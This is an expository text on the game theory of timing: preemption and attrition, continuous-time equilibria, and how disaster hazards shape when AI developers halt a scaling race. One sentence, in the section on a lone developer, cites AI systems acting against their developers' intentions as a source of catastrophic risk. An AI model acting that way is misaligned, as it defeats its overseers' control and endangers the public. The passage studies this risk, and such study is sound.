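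The result is different if a firm still bears costs after it gives up. For example, when companies disagree about a technical standard, they all bear costs until the industry adopts one, including those that have stopped promoting their own. If a firm's costs stay the same after it gives up, its exit time depends neither on K nor on what the other firms do.

Levin's notes cover the cases in between. If a firm pays a tenth of the full cost after leaving, it can either stay and pay the full cost while the next-weakest rivals drop out, or leave first and pay a tenth of the cost while the same rivals drop out in the next stage. It is indifferent between the two only if the next stage runs ten times more slowly. With five firms and one prize, the first stage therefore runs a thousand times faster than the final contest between two firms. As the cost after leaving approaches zero, so does the length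 of the early stages.

### Acting too early and giving way too late

Preemption leads parties to act too early, while attrition leads them to give way too late. In the adoption example, the threat of preemption brought the first adoption forward by about four years. In the symmetric contest for a prize of 10, losses are smallest if one side gives way at the start, but the contestants wait 5 periods on average. A risk of disaster during the wait would add to those losses.

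Preemption and waiting both destroy value because identical rivals compete away the benefit of the better role. That role is being first in a preemption game and being second in a war of attrition.

The same firms may have a reason to preempt each other at first and to wait later. Hendricks and colleagues describe a model of technology adoption in which leading is initially worth more than following but later worth less. Early on, each firm has a reason to adopt before its rival. If neither has adopted by the time following becomes worth more, each would rather wait for the other to go first.

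## Subgame perfection when time is continuous

In the preemption equilibrium of the adoption example, one firm adopts at 5.20 years and the other at 15.35. An observer would see only those dates, but a subgame-perfect equilibrium also needs plans that make both firms willing to keep to them. Such plans are hard to write down in continuous time.

Suppose firm A is meant to lead at 5.20. The payoff from leading keeps rising until 9.24, so A will adopt at 5.20 only if B would otherwise adopt almost immediately. If B plans to wait until 15.35 whatever happens, A will wait until 9.24. If B plans to adopt at 5.30 unless A has already done so, A will wait until just before 5.30. To make A adopt at 5.20, B would have to plan to adopt at the first moment after 5.20, but there is no such moment, because another date always lies between 5.20 and any later one. If B plans to adopt at exactly 5.20, both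 firms adopt at the same time and each loses 0.90.

Riedel and Steg point out this gap in several models of investment under uncertainty, including Weeds's. In those models, the follower plans to wait until its own late entry date. It may end up doing so in equilibrium, but that plan cannot be its strategy, because a leader who faced it would have no reason to hurry.

Randomizing does not help if a mixed strategy is only a probability distribution over dates. Laraki and colleagues explain why with the game in which two players can grab the same dollar. If the players can act only at separate dates, then in the one symmetric equilibrium each grabs with probability 1/2 at every date until somebody succeeds, and each expects a payoff of zero. As the dates move closer together, a player following this strategy will almost certainly have grabbed within any short interval, so the distribution over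 dates approaches "grab at once". But two players who both grab at once always collide and lose 1 each, because the distribution includes only when they act, not how often they would have avoided each other.

### Acting at random on a fine grid

Fudenberg and Tirole's remedy was to put the missing probability into the strategy itself. Suppose that firms can act only at dates so close together that L, F and M hardly change from one to the next. At each date, as long as neither firm has acted, each acts with probability p. A firm that never acts gets F, because its rival will act sooner or later. A firm that acts now gets M if its rival acts too, and L if it does not. The firm will randomize only if the two choices are equally good, which means

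pM + (1 − p)L = F, so p = (L − F)/(L − M).

At any one date, both firms act with probability p² and exactly one acts with probability 2p(1 − p). If neither acts, they face the same situation at the next date. The chance that the contest ends in a collision is therefore

p²/(p² + 2p(1 − p)) = p/(2 − p),

and each firm leads alone with probability (1 − p)/(2 − p).

If L is 3.2, F is 2.8 and M is 1.2, each firm acts with probability 0.2 at each date. They collide with probability 0.11, and each leads alone with probability 0.44. The average payoff is 2.8, the same as F, so the risk of collision cancels the advantage of leading. The contest lasts about 2.8 dates on average, which is nearly three days if the dates are a day apart, or three seconds if they are a second apart. A finer grid shortens the delay toward zero but doesn't change the probabilities of colliding or leading alone.

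An extended mixed strategy therefore has two parts. One is an ordinary distribution over dates. The other is the probability p, which determines who leads, or whether the firms collide, when both try to act at the same instant. In the adoption example, the extended strategies give the following results if neither firm has adopted by a given year:

| Year | p | Chance of a collision | Chance that a given firm leads alone |
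|---|---|---|---|
| 5.20 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.13 | 7% | 46% |
| 8 | 0.41 | 26% | 37% |
| 12 | 0.79 | 66% | 17% |

Only the first row occurs in equilibrium, but the later rows show the missing threat. If neither firm had adopted by year 6 or year 8, the contest would end at once and each firm would expect only the follower's 2.78, so neither can gain by waiting past 5.20 to lead at a better date.

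One firm adopts at 5.20 even though p is zero then, as the limit of the grid shows. After 5.20, p rises by about 0.17 a year. If firms had one chance a day to adopt, the first adoption would come about 40 days after 5.20 on average, with a 1% chance of a collision. If they had one chance an hour, it would come about 8 days after 5.20, with a 0.2% chance of a collision. In the limit, the delay and the chance of a collision both fall to zero, and each firm is equally likely to be the one that adopts.

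Some models assume instead that a coin toss settles every tie. Riedel and Steg object that this assumes away one of the main risks of such a contest. In the adoption example, a coin toss would not change what happens at 5.20. But two firms that somehow reached year 8 would each expect 3.29 instead of 2.78, so the assumption matters whenever leading is already worth more than following.

### Continuous time as a limit

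Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, gave a general account of when a continuous-time game is a true limit of discrete-time games. They treat continuous time as "discrete time, but with a grid that is infinitely fine", and consider only pure strategies, which involve no randomizing. They allow a class of strategies whose outcomes approach the same limit as the grid gets finer, whichever sequence of grids is used. That limit is the outcome of the continuous-time game.

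The equilibrium results use ε-equilibrium, which is weaker than exact equilibrium because it requires only that no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its plan. If a sequence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibria on finer and finer time grids closely approaches a continuous-time profile while ε shrinks to zero, that profile is an exact equilibrium in continuous time. Conversely, under weak conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium in continuous time has an ε-equilibrium close to it on any sufficiently fine grid.

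The second result does not guarantee an exact equilibrium on the grid. In the version of the example where firms already sell an old product, late joint adoption unravels on any grid. But with daily dates, a firm that adopts one day early gains only about 0.0008 on a payoff of 12.78, so late joint adoption is still an ε-equilibrium for quite a small ε.

### When only approximate equilibria exist

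Laraki and colleagues keep ordinary distributions over dates and accept approximate equilibria. They prove that, for every ε > 0, a two-player timing game with discounting has a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium if payoffs are bounded and change continuously over time. In the 2005 published version, they state the result for Markov strategies, which depend only on current conditions that affect payoffs.

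The proof divides time into intervals so short that payoffs hardly change within them, then works backward from a distant end date. In each interval, both players act, neither acts, or only one acts. Sometimes a player acts at a random moment within the interval, so that the other cannot aim for the same moment.

A simple game shows why the result cannot guarantee an exact equilibrium. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if exactly one of them acts first, and nothing if they act together or never act. If player 1 acts at a random moment during the first day, player 2 has no chance of matching it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the delay lowers player 1's payoff by at most 0.00014. Player 1 can get as close to 1 as it likes by choosing the moment from a shorter period, so any plan that yields less than 1 can be improved. It can get the full 1 only if exactly one player acts at the very start,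 but player 2 would then gain by changing its own choice to produce a tie or a delay.

With three players, even approximate equilibria can fail to exist. In Laraki and colleagues' example, players 1, 2 and 3 sit in a circle. A player who acts alone gets 1, the next player gets 0 and the one after that loses 1. If two players act together, the one sitting just before the other gets 0, the other loses 1 and the player who stayed out gets 1. If all three act together, they all get 0.

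If there were a real chance that nobody acted at the start, each player could expect a payoff of almost 1 in that event by acting immediately afterwards. The three players cannot all expect this, because payoffs always sum to zero. So some player must be almost certain to act at the start. But if player 1 acts, player 2 prefers to stay out, player 3 then prefers to act as well, and player 1 would do better to stay out. On a grid of separate dates, a three-player game with constant payoffs always has an approximate equilibrium, so the problem here comes from continuous time.

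The two approaches also differ on the dollar game. With ordinary distributions, the game has no symmetric ε-equilibrium when ε is small. It has an exact equilibrium in which one player always grabs and the other never does, but this leaves unexplained why identical players would accept different roles. Extended strategies avoid this problem because the roles are determined in the contest. However, Laraki and colleagues' approximate equilibria need no new kind of strategy, and they remain approximate equilibria when players can act only at separate, closely spaced dates.

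### Random markets

If demand or costs fluctuate, calendar dates are not enough to describe where a subgame starts. Suppose a firm plans to invest when demand first reaches 100. Subgame perfection requires a plan for what it would do if demand reached 100 and it failed to invest. That moment could fall on any of infinitely many dates, each with probability zero, and separate plans for every date may not form a coherent plan for that moment. Riedel and Steg therefore let a subgame start at any stopping time, such as "the first time demand reaches 100". Each firm needs a plan for every stopping time, and its plans for two stopping times must agree wherever those times coincide.

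Riedel and Steg also had to loosen Fudenberg and Tirole's definition, which requires p to rise smoothly from zero as leading becomes worth more than following, but a payoff that follows a random path is usually jagged. They work directly with limits of the outcome probabilities, which lets them treat unequal players too. Each player's p must then make the other player indifferent, so it depends on the other's payoffs.

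In this version of the dollar game, an American plays against a European, who has to change the dollar into euros if he wins it. If they collide, each pays one unit of their own currency. When a dollar buys 0.90 euros, the American grabs with probability 0.47 and the European with probability 0.50. The European has less to gain relative to the penalty but wins alone slightly more often, 36% of the time against 32%, for the same reason that the player with the weaker incentive wins more often in the randomized war of attrition.

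Riedel and Steg prove that if payoffs move continuously and the payoff from leading tends to rise, there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which firms wait until leading is attractive to both, and then one of them acts. This result can fail if payoffs jump. Suppose firm 1 has a good technology for making a new product, while firm 2 has a poor one but will catch up at a hazard rate λ of 5% a year. The discount rate r is also 5%. Investing now is worth 1 to firm 2, and following is worth 1.2, valued at the time firm 1 invests. Catching up would raise firm 2's payoff from leading to at least 2.5.

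Firm 2 should not wait to catch up, because once it does, both firms want to lead, and preemption leaves each with only the follower's payoff. Discounted to today, that payoff is worth 1.2 × λ/(r + λ) = 0.6 to firm 2, less than the 1 it can have now. The game has equilibria in which firm 1 invests at once and others in which firm 2 does, but none in which both wait for firm 2 to catch up. When payoffs move continuously, firms can act at the moment when L equals F and lose nothing to collisions, but a jump in payoffs skips that moment.

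### When one market produces both attrition and preemption

Steg and Thijssen study a duopoly in which the firms may want to go first at one time and second at another. Both sell in an old market where competition has driven profits to zero. Either can pay to switch to a new market, after which each firm has a market to itself. The switching firm earns Y a year and the other earns X, before some fixed costs, and both amounts fluctuate randomly.

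In their numerical example, switching first is better whenever Y exceeds X by more than 6.3, and the firms then preempt each other. If Y is below that line but still high, the firms are in a war of attrition, where each would profit from switching but would prefer its rival to switch. If Y is low, neither firm loses anything by waiting. Since X and Y vary randomly, the firms may enter and leave the attrition region several times before anyone switches.

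Steg and Thijssen prove that solving the preemption and attrition parts of such a game separately and joining the answers gives the wrong solution. A firm that did not have to worry about preemption would switch once Y reached 17.45, so the joined solution would wrongly have firms wait until Y reached 17.45 or preemption began, whichever came first.

The reason is that preemption depends on how the two markets compare, so it can start when both are doing badly. If X falls to 3, preemption begins when Y is only 9.3. Switching is then worth about 5, compared with about 141 when Y is 17.45. A firm that waits for a better moment risks being caught in preemption when switching is worth little, so waiting starts to reduce its expected payoff earlier than it otherwise would. By the paper's approximate calculation, the war of attrition already starts at a Y of about 13.7 when X is 10, and at about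 16.1 when X is 20. Each firm's concession rate depends on where the war of attrition begins, which in turn depends on what the firms expect from preemption later.

Randomness also means that both firms may still be waiting when the war of attrition ends and preemption begins. When X is 10, each firm's concession rate is 0.16 a year at a Y of 15 and 0.9 at a Y of 16, and it grows without limit as Y approaches 16.3, where preemption begins. If X and Y changed smoothly and predictably, one firm would be certain to concede before then. With s years left, the gap between F and L would be roughly proportional to s, so the concession rate would be roughly proportional to 1/s, which adds up to infinity as s goes to zero. On a random path, the gap is typically proportional to √s, so the rate is proportional to 1/√s, which adds up to a finite total.

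Of 3,000 simulated paths that started with X at 6 and Y at 8, 80% ended in preemption and 20% in attrition. Steg and Thijssen (2023), in *Strategic investment with positive externalities*, found a similar split, 88% to 12%, in a later version of the model with different numbers. They also calculated how much value firms lose by following the joined solution, and found the largest losses near the corner where the two regions meet.

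The separate solutions can be joined if nothing is random, because the firms know in advance which phase comes next and what it will be worth. Steg and Thijssen show that the feedback also disappears in the usual models with a single source of risk. Their result requires that the two markets can diverge unpredictably.

### Why the scaling race avoids the problem

Fudenberg and Koh need no extended strategies for their race between two firms that must decide when to halt, because each firm's payoff varies continuously with the dates on which the two actually halt. If one halts a day after the other, their technologies, profits and risk of disaster are almost the same as if they had halted together.

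In the adoption game, a firm that adopts in year 6, a moment before its rival would, gets 3.22 instead of the −0.10 it would get from a tie, because the rival sees the adoption and waits another nine years. Both firms therefore try to adopt first and risk adopting at the same time. In the scaling race, the firm that halts second does better, so neither has a reason to rush, and a firm that expects to halt at the same time as its rival can wait to see whether the rival halts. In equilibrium, the firms halt together only at a date when a firm that saw its rival halt would want to halt immediately too. L, F and M are equal at that date.

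## What a hazard rate does to the cost of delay

So far, delay has cost the players interest, lost profit or the expense of a contest. If a disaster may also strike while they wait, the same hazard rate, say 5% a year, can bring a decision forward or put it back, depending on what the disaster would destroy and what would end the risk.

### One firm waiting to adopt

In the earlier adoption problem with no rival, the technology costs C = 20·exp(−0.15t) and earns the firm 1 a year, and the discount rate r is 0.05. Without a hazard, the firm adopts in year 9.24, when the yearly saving from delay, 0.2C, has fallen to 1.

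Suppose that a disaster may destroy the firm, at a hazard rate λ of 5% a year, whether or not it has adopted the technology. If disaster strikes while the firm is waiting, it has avoided paying for a technology it would have lost. This adds 0.05C to the yearly saving from delay, so the firm adopts when 0.25C = 1, which gives a cost of 4 and a date of 10.73. A discount rate of 10% and no hazard would give the same date.

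The hazard has the opposite effect if it threatens only the opportunity to adopt. For example, a regulator might stop issuing licenses to new adopters but let existing ones carry on. Adoption then switches the danger off, while waiting puts a project worth 20 − C at risk. The firm adopts when

0.2C = 1 + 0.05(20 − C),

which gives a cost of 8 and a date of 6.11.

Adoption can also create a risk, such as a new machine breaking down beyond repair. The machine's income is then worth 1/(r + λ) = 10 instead of 20, and postponing adoption for a year costs 5% of that, or 0.5. The firm waits until 0.2C = 0.5, in year 13.86.

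| What a 5% hazard destroys | Cost at adoption | Best date | Value of the plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no hazard) | 5.0 | 9.24 | 9.45 |
| Everything, before or after adoption | 4.0 | 10.73 | 2.05 |
| Only the opportunity to adopt | 8.0 | 6.11 | 6.51 |
| Only the technology once adopted | 2.5 | 13.86 | 3.75 |

The hazard that destroys everything reduces the plan's value by 78% but moves the date by only a year and a half. A firm's change in timing is therefore a poor guide to how much danger it faces.

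Preemption is an extreme case of a hazard to the opportunity. In a market with room for one adopter, a firm that knew only that its rival would adopt at a rate of 5% a year would choose to adopt at date 6.11. If the rate were 20%, it would choose 3.13. As the rate grows without limit, the chosen date approaches 0, which is also the adoption date under preemption when the follower gets nothing.

### A contest that may end in disaster

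Suppose again that two sides in a war of attrition compete for a prize worth v, and that waiting costs each of them c per period. While the contest lasts, a disaster may strike at rate λ. It would end the contest and destroy the prize, and each side would also lose an asset worth W. The danger ends if either side gives way.

Over a short interval dt, staying costs c·dt, loses the asset with probability λ·dt and wins the prize with probability h·dt, where h is the rival's concession rate. A side is indifferent between staying and leaving if

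h = (c + λW)/v.

A side that is indifferent between staying and leaving expects to gain nothing from the rest of the contest, so the possible loss of the prize is not a separate cost.

With v and W both equal to 10 and c equal to 1, the symmetric equilibrium gives these results:

| Hazard rate of disaster | Each side's concession rate | Average length in periods | Chance that the contest ends in disaster |
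|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.86 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 31% |

Danger makes both sides give way sooner, but not soon enough to cancel the added risk. The contest ends in disaster with probability λ/(λ + 2h). When λ is large, the ordinary cost of waiting hardly matters and h is close to λW/v. The concession rates and the hazard then rise in proportion, and the chance of disaster tends to

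1/(1 + 2W/v).

This is 83% if the asset is worth a tenth of the prize, one third if it is worth as much as the prize, and about 5% if it is worth ten times the prize. Having a lot to lose compared with what they might win protects the contestants, and a more urgent danger does not replace that protection.

The hazard leaves the contestants no worse off, since each expects to gain nothing from the symmetric contest with or without it. At a hazard of 0.05, each side wins 43% of the time, for an expected gain of 4.29. This is offset by expected losses of 2.86 from waiting and 1.43 from disasters. People outside the contest who would suffer in a disaster are worse off, and the concession rate does not depend on their losses. They would be better off in one of the equilibria in which one side leaves at once, because the contest then ends before a disaster can occur.

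The formula also assumes that the danger ends when one side concedes. If the danger continued anyway, a side could not protect its asset by conceding, so the term λW would drop out and the concession rate would return to c/v. A loss that a player suffers whatever it chooses does not affect its choice, a point also central to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The scaling race lies between these cases, because the danger ends only when both firms have halted.

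### One developer scaling alone

A developer with no rival faces the trade-off. As in the scaling race, its technology advances at a fixed speed, so t denotes both the date and the technology level. Its profit flow is π(t), and the disaster, which would end all profit, arrives at rate λ(t).

Suppose first that the danger ends when development does. A developer that halts keeps π a year forever, which is worth π/r. If it scales for another instant dt, it raises this value by the proportion (π′/π)dt and loses all of it with probability λ·dt. It therefore halts when

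π′/π ≤ λ(t).

The left side is the proportional growth rate of profit. The discount rate cancels out because the developer stands to lose the same sum, π/r, that it hopes to increase. A higher discount rate therefore reduces the potential loss and the potential gain by the same proportion.

If the danger instead stays at the level reached when development ends, halting is worth only π/(r + λ). The developer now bears the current hazard whether it halts or not, so only the increase in the hazard counts against scaling further. Fudenberg and Koh derive the condition in their online appendix:

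π′/π ≤ λ′(t)/(r + λ(t)).

For example, suppose that profit π starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 0.5, the hazard λ is 0.1·exp(0.4t), and r is 0.1. If the danger is temporary, the developer halts when the hazard reaches 0.5, which is at t = ln(5)/0.4 = 4.02. If the danger is persistent, the developer never halts. Profit grows at 0.5 while r + λ grows at less than 0.4, so the value of halting, π/(r + λ), keeps rising and it is always better to halt a little later.

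| The developer halts | Chance of disaster by then | Value if the danger ends on halting | Value if the danger persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0% | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| At 4.02 | 63% | 24.7 | 9.4 |
| Never | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Stopping at 4.02 gives the developer a permanent income if it ends the danger. If the danger continues, the developer faces a 50% annual hazard and can expect only two more years of profit.

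A persistent danger can make a developer halt earlier than a temporary one would. If profit grows at 0.3 instead of 0.5, a developer facing a temporary danger halts at 2.75, whatever its discount rate r. A developer facing a persistent danger halts at 1.01 if r is 0.05 but at 4.48 if r is 0.2. The more patient developer halts earlier because it gives more weight to the future years of higher hazard. If the hazard is the same at every technology level, λ′ is zero and halting does not reduce the hazard, so a developer whose profit is still growing continues, however high the hazard is.

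Which rule applies depends on how the disaster would happen. Fudenberg and Koh describe a technology that becomes catastrophic when it crosses an unknown threshold, so a developer that halts before that point is safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), some of the danger comes from using a capable AI system, because a system that might act against its developers' intentions has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Both models are meant to cover loss of control over AI, so the type of disaster alone does not determine whether halting ends the risk.

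The same comparison of profit growth and hazard, made for two firms, gives the floor and ceiling of the scaling race.

### What a planner would accept

The developer in the example accepts a 63% chance of ruin because it values money in proportion to its amount. Economists who study society's choice instead imagine a planner who maximizes people's well-being and who values extra consumption less as people grow richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when such a planner should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop, given that AI may raise economic growth but may also cause human extinction.

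To see how much the change of objective matters, keep the temporary danger from the example and let consumption grow at 0.5, as profit did. The halting rule has the same form, with the growth of well-being in place of the growth of profit. Suppose that well-being is 4 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, which starts at 1. A year of life is then initially worth four times a year's consumption. Well-being grows at a rate of

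0.5/(4 + 0.5t).

Well-being initially grows at 12.5%, just above the initial hazard of 10%. The planner stops after about five months (0.43 years), having accepted a 4.6% chance of disaster. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, well-being initially grows at only 8.3%, and the planner never starts. By this standard, a profit-maximizing developer would therefore continue for much too long, even if it had no competitors and stood to lose everything in a disaster.

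The newsletter *AI acceleration* describes an important exception in Jones's findings: people might accept more risk if AI could help them live longer. Extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does, and years of life are also what people would lose in an extinction.

### When standing still is dangerous

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that framing a planner's decision as a choice between growth and survival assumes that stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops developing is still exposed to it. Even at a constant hazard of 1% a year, its chance of surviving five centuries is below 1%.

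In an earlier draft of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start with a hazard rate that depends only on the technology level A. To get the total hazard, multiply the hazard rate at each level by the time spent there, then add up the results. Moving through the same levels faster reduces the time spent at each and cannot raise the total. If a period of danger has a total hazard of 1, society has a 37% chance of surviving it. At twice the speed, the total hazard is 0.5 and the chance of survival is 61%, even though society reaches the most dangerous levels sooner.

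This argument helps only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If the hazard never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. The draft gives an economic reason why it might fall. Societies can give up some consumption for safety, and richer societies are willing to give up more. The hazard may therefore rise at first and then decline, as some kinds of pollution do during economic development.

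In their model, a society with technology A consumes Ax, where x is the share of its potential consumption that it keeps, and its hazard is proportional to A^α·x^β, with β larger than α. If α is 1, β is 2 and technology improves a hundredfold, society can keep the hazard unchanged by consuming a tenth of what it could, which is still ten times as much as before. It can also cut the hazard to a tenth of its old level and still consume about three times as much as before.

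The argument also assumes that every technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. Safety measures then improve with calendar time, not with technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and society survives with a probability of 14%. If A grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and survival is impossible. A society would have good reason to delay dangerous technologies while its defenses caught up, if it could.

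The argument so far concerns only the danger of being at a given technology level, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Transition risk is their term for the danger of moving to a new level, as when each experiment might go wrong. If the risk per experiment does not depend on the pace, running the experiments sooner does not change the total risk, but never running them avoids it.

A passage from the 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), considers a hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, faster growth increases transition risk, and the safest growth rate may be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

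For example, suppose that a society must pass through ten technology levels to reach safety. It faces a state hazard of 1% a year on the way, and moving at s levels a year adds a transition hazard of 4% × s² a year. The journey takes 10/s years, so the total hazard is

0.1/s + 0.4s.

The safest speed is half a level a year, which gives a 33% chance of disaster. At half or twice that speed the chance is 39%, and at a tenth of a level a year it is 65%. So slowing down reduces the risk for a society moving faster than half a level a year and raises it for one already moving slower. 2PM concludes that slowing technological progress usually makes catastrophe more likely, which holds only if societies are usually below the safest speed. The abstract of the 2025 version makes a more qualified claim, that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and possibly high, and that consumption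 and safety do not conflict below that rate.

In the scaling race, all the danger is transition risk and the speed is fixed, so halting removes the danger. Gan models an AI developer that faces both transition risk and state risk, and adds safety research that lowers the hazard of every later system. A pause in development removes the transition risk while it lasts but leaves the state risk. Whether a pause reduces the total risk therefore depends largely on what the developer learns during it.

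Gan bases the model's numbers on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the model, eighteen months of development at full speed carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the developer devotes all its computing power to safety research, the hazard at a given level of capability halves about every 2.9 months. Doing this research before development can reduce the chance of catastrophe to 8% without delaying any milestone by more than a year, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan's main estimate. If the developer learned nothing from the research, pausing before the same development would only add months of state risk.

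## How far a race goes when every halt is seen at once

If halting ends the danger, a developer working alone halts once its profit no longer grows proportionally faster than the hazard. With a rival, a firm's profit growth also depends on how far the rival has got, and its own halt does not end the danger. Fudenberg and Koh derive a floor and a ceiling on how far two such firms go if each sees immediately when the other halts.

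The paper begins with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

### The model

Two firms start from the same point and each advances one level a year, so a firm that has been developing for t years has reached level t. Each firm chooses only when to halt, and halting is final. Fudenberg and Koh defend this assumption by pointing to the cost of rebuilding the teams and infrastructure needed to restart.

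A firm at level x with a rival at level y earns π(x, y) a year, even after it has halted. While at least one firm is developing, a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good can strike at the rate λ(t), where t is the frontier. A firm that halts at date a, while its rival halts at date b, has an expected payoff of

U(a, b) = ∫ exp(−rs − Λ(s)) · π(min(s, a), min(s, b)) ds,

with the integral running over all dates s from 0 onward. Λ(s) is the total hazard accumulated by date s. It grows at the rate λ(s) until the later of the two halts and stays constant after that. The term min(s, a) means that the firm's technology advances with time until date a and then stays where it is. The payoff counts only the firm's own profits, so harm to anyone else plays no part in the decision.

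Since the danger comes from crossing an unknown threshold, two firms side by side are no more dangerous than one.

The remaining assumptions concern m(x, y), the proportional rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own technology advances.

- The hazard never falls as the frontier advances.
- A firm's profit rises with its own level and falls with its rival's.
- m(x, y) never falls when the rival advances. Relative to current profit, a stronger rival makes further progress at least as valuable as before. Economists call this property log-supermodularity.
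- If the rival stands still, m(x, y) − λ(x) falls steadily as the firm pulls ahead. A firm that no longer finds it worth continuing would therefore not change its mind further on.
- Expected payoffs are finite.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is a score contest, in which each firm wins a share of a prize according to how its technology compares with its rival's. Suppose that the prize is exp(0.3x) and that the firm's share of it is

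exp(γx)/(exp(γx) + exp(γy)).

The number γ measures how sensitive market shares are to a lead. If γ is 1, a firm one level ahead gets 73% of the market. A firm's profit growth is then 0.3 plus its rival's share, because it has more to gain when the rival still holds a lot of the market. Let the hazard be 0.2·exp(0.4t) and the discount rate r be 0.1.

| Frontier | Hazard | Profit growth if the rival is level | Profit growth if the rival is still at 0 |
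|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1.91 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 3.47 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

### Why neither firm passes the ceiling

The ceiling is the first level t at which m(t, t) ≤ λ(t). A firm would halt there even if its rival, at the same level, went no further. In the example, m(t, t) is always 0.8, so the ceiling solves 0.2·exp(0.4t) = 0.8, which gives t = 2.5·ln 4, or about 3.47.

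The proof starts with the case in which one firm has already halted and works back from there.

1. Suppose that only firm B is still developing when it reaches the ceiling. Firm A has halted at the same level or a lower one. If A were level with B, B's profit growth would be no higher than the hazard. A weaker rival cannot raise that growth, and the comparison gets worse as B pulls ahead. B therefore halts at once.
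2. Now suppose that both firms are still developing at the ceiling. If A halts, B sees it and is left alone, so B halts at once too. By halting, A can therefore secure a safe income of π(t, t) a year forever.
3. Suppose that A continues instead. The best it could hope for is that B stands still and that the danger ends as soon as A halts. Even then, A would do better to halt at the ceiling. In reality B may advance, which lowers A's profit, or continue after A has halted, which prolongs the danger. Halting at the ceiling is therefore better for A, and the same is true for B.

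This argument depends on subgame perfection. Suppose both firms plan never to halt, whatever the other does. If A halts alone, the danger remains and B takes A's customers, so A is worse off. In the example, racing forever is worth 1.64 to each firm, while halting at the start against a rival that never halts is worth 0.47. The two plans are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and they make disaster certain. But they are not subgame perfect, because a firm left alone at the ceiling would want to halt rather than carry out its threat to keep racing.

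A threat to hold out can be credible in a war of attrition, where the side that quits second gets more. At the ceiling, the second firm halts at the same moment as the first and gets the same payoff, so neither gains by waiting. If news of a halt took time to arrive, the second firm would again have an advantage.

### Why the frontier always reaches the floor

The floor is the first level t at which m(t, 0) ≤ λ(t). This is where a firm would halt if its rival had never left the start. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm a monopolist, although in the score contest its rival still has a 13% share at that point. In the example, the floor solves

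0.3 + 1/(exp(t) + 1) = 0.2·exp(0.4t),

which gives t ≈ 1.91.

If the firms halt at different dates, the last one to halt has a rival at level 0 or higher, so its profit growth is at least m(x, 0). Because m(x, 0) is greater than the hazard at every level below the floor, the firm continues at least to the floor.

The race could end below the floor only if both firms halted at the same moment, but each would then gain by waiting an instant, seeing the other halt and continuing alone. Suppose both plan to halt at 1.01. A firm that keeps to the plan will have a safe income worth 6.78 at that date. If it instead lets its rival halt first, it does best to continue until 2.34. Its expected payoff is then 9.31, despite a 41% chance of disaster before it halts. The rival's expected payoff is only 1.96.

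Choosing dates at random does not help. If the firms randomize independently, they can halt together with positive probability only if both assign positive probability to the same date. Each would then gain by shifting that probability slightly later.

Every subgame-perfect equilibrium in the example therefore ends with a frontier between 1.91 and 3.47 and a chance of disaster between 44% and 78%. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium at these parameter values in which both firms halt at the upper limit of 3.47.

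### What the firms would choose together

The firms themselves would prefer to halt earlier. If they had to halt at the same date, they would get the following:

| Both firms halt at | Chance of disaster | Expected payoff of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.00 |
| 1.01 | 22% | 5.27 |
| 1.91 (the floor) | 44% | 5.03 |
| 3.47 (the ceiling) | 78% | 3.64 |
| Never | 100% | 1.64 |

The best common date is 2.5·ln 1.5, or about 1.01. When the firms advance together, their shares stay at one half, so each firm's profit grows at a rate of only 0.3. They therefore do best to halt when the hazard reaches 0.3. A firm deciding alone also counts the customers it could take from its rival, but not the rival's loss of those customers, so the ceiling lies beyond the best common date whatever the profit function. At the ceiling in this example, both firms are worse off than if neither had begun.

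Amodei's doubt about enforcement matters for the 1.01 outcome. The firms need no agreement to halt by 3.47, because each knows that the other will match its halt. They would need a binding agreement to halt at 1.01, because each would gain by continuing after the other halted.

### What moves the two bounds

The ceiling depends on profit growth when the firms are tied, and the floor depends on profit growth when the rival is still at the start. Fudenberg and Koh show that raising either growth rate at every level can only raise the corresponding bound, while a higher hazard can only lower both bounds.

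In the score contest, the strength of rivalry is the share sensitivity γ. With everything else as before, the bounds are:

| Share sensitivity γ | Floor | Ceiling | Chance of disaster at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.53 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 94% |
| 3 | 1.38 | 5.49 | 98% |

If γ is zero, each firm's share is one half whatever happens, and both bounds equal the best common date. As γ rises, the upper bound rises without limit. The lower bound rises at first, because a firm whose rival is behind can still gain some share. It later falls, because when γ is high even a modest lead already wins almost the whole market.

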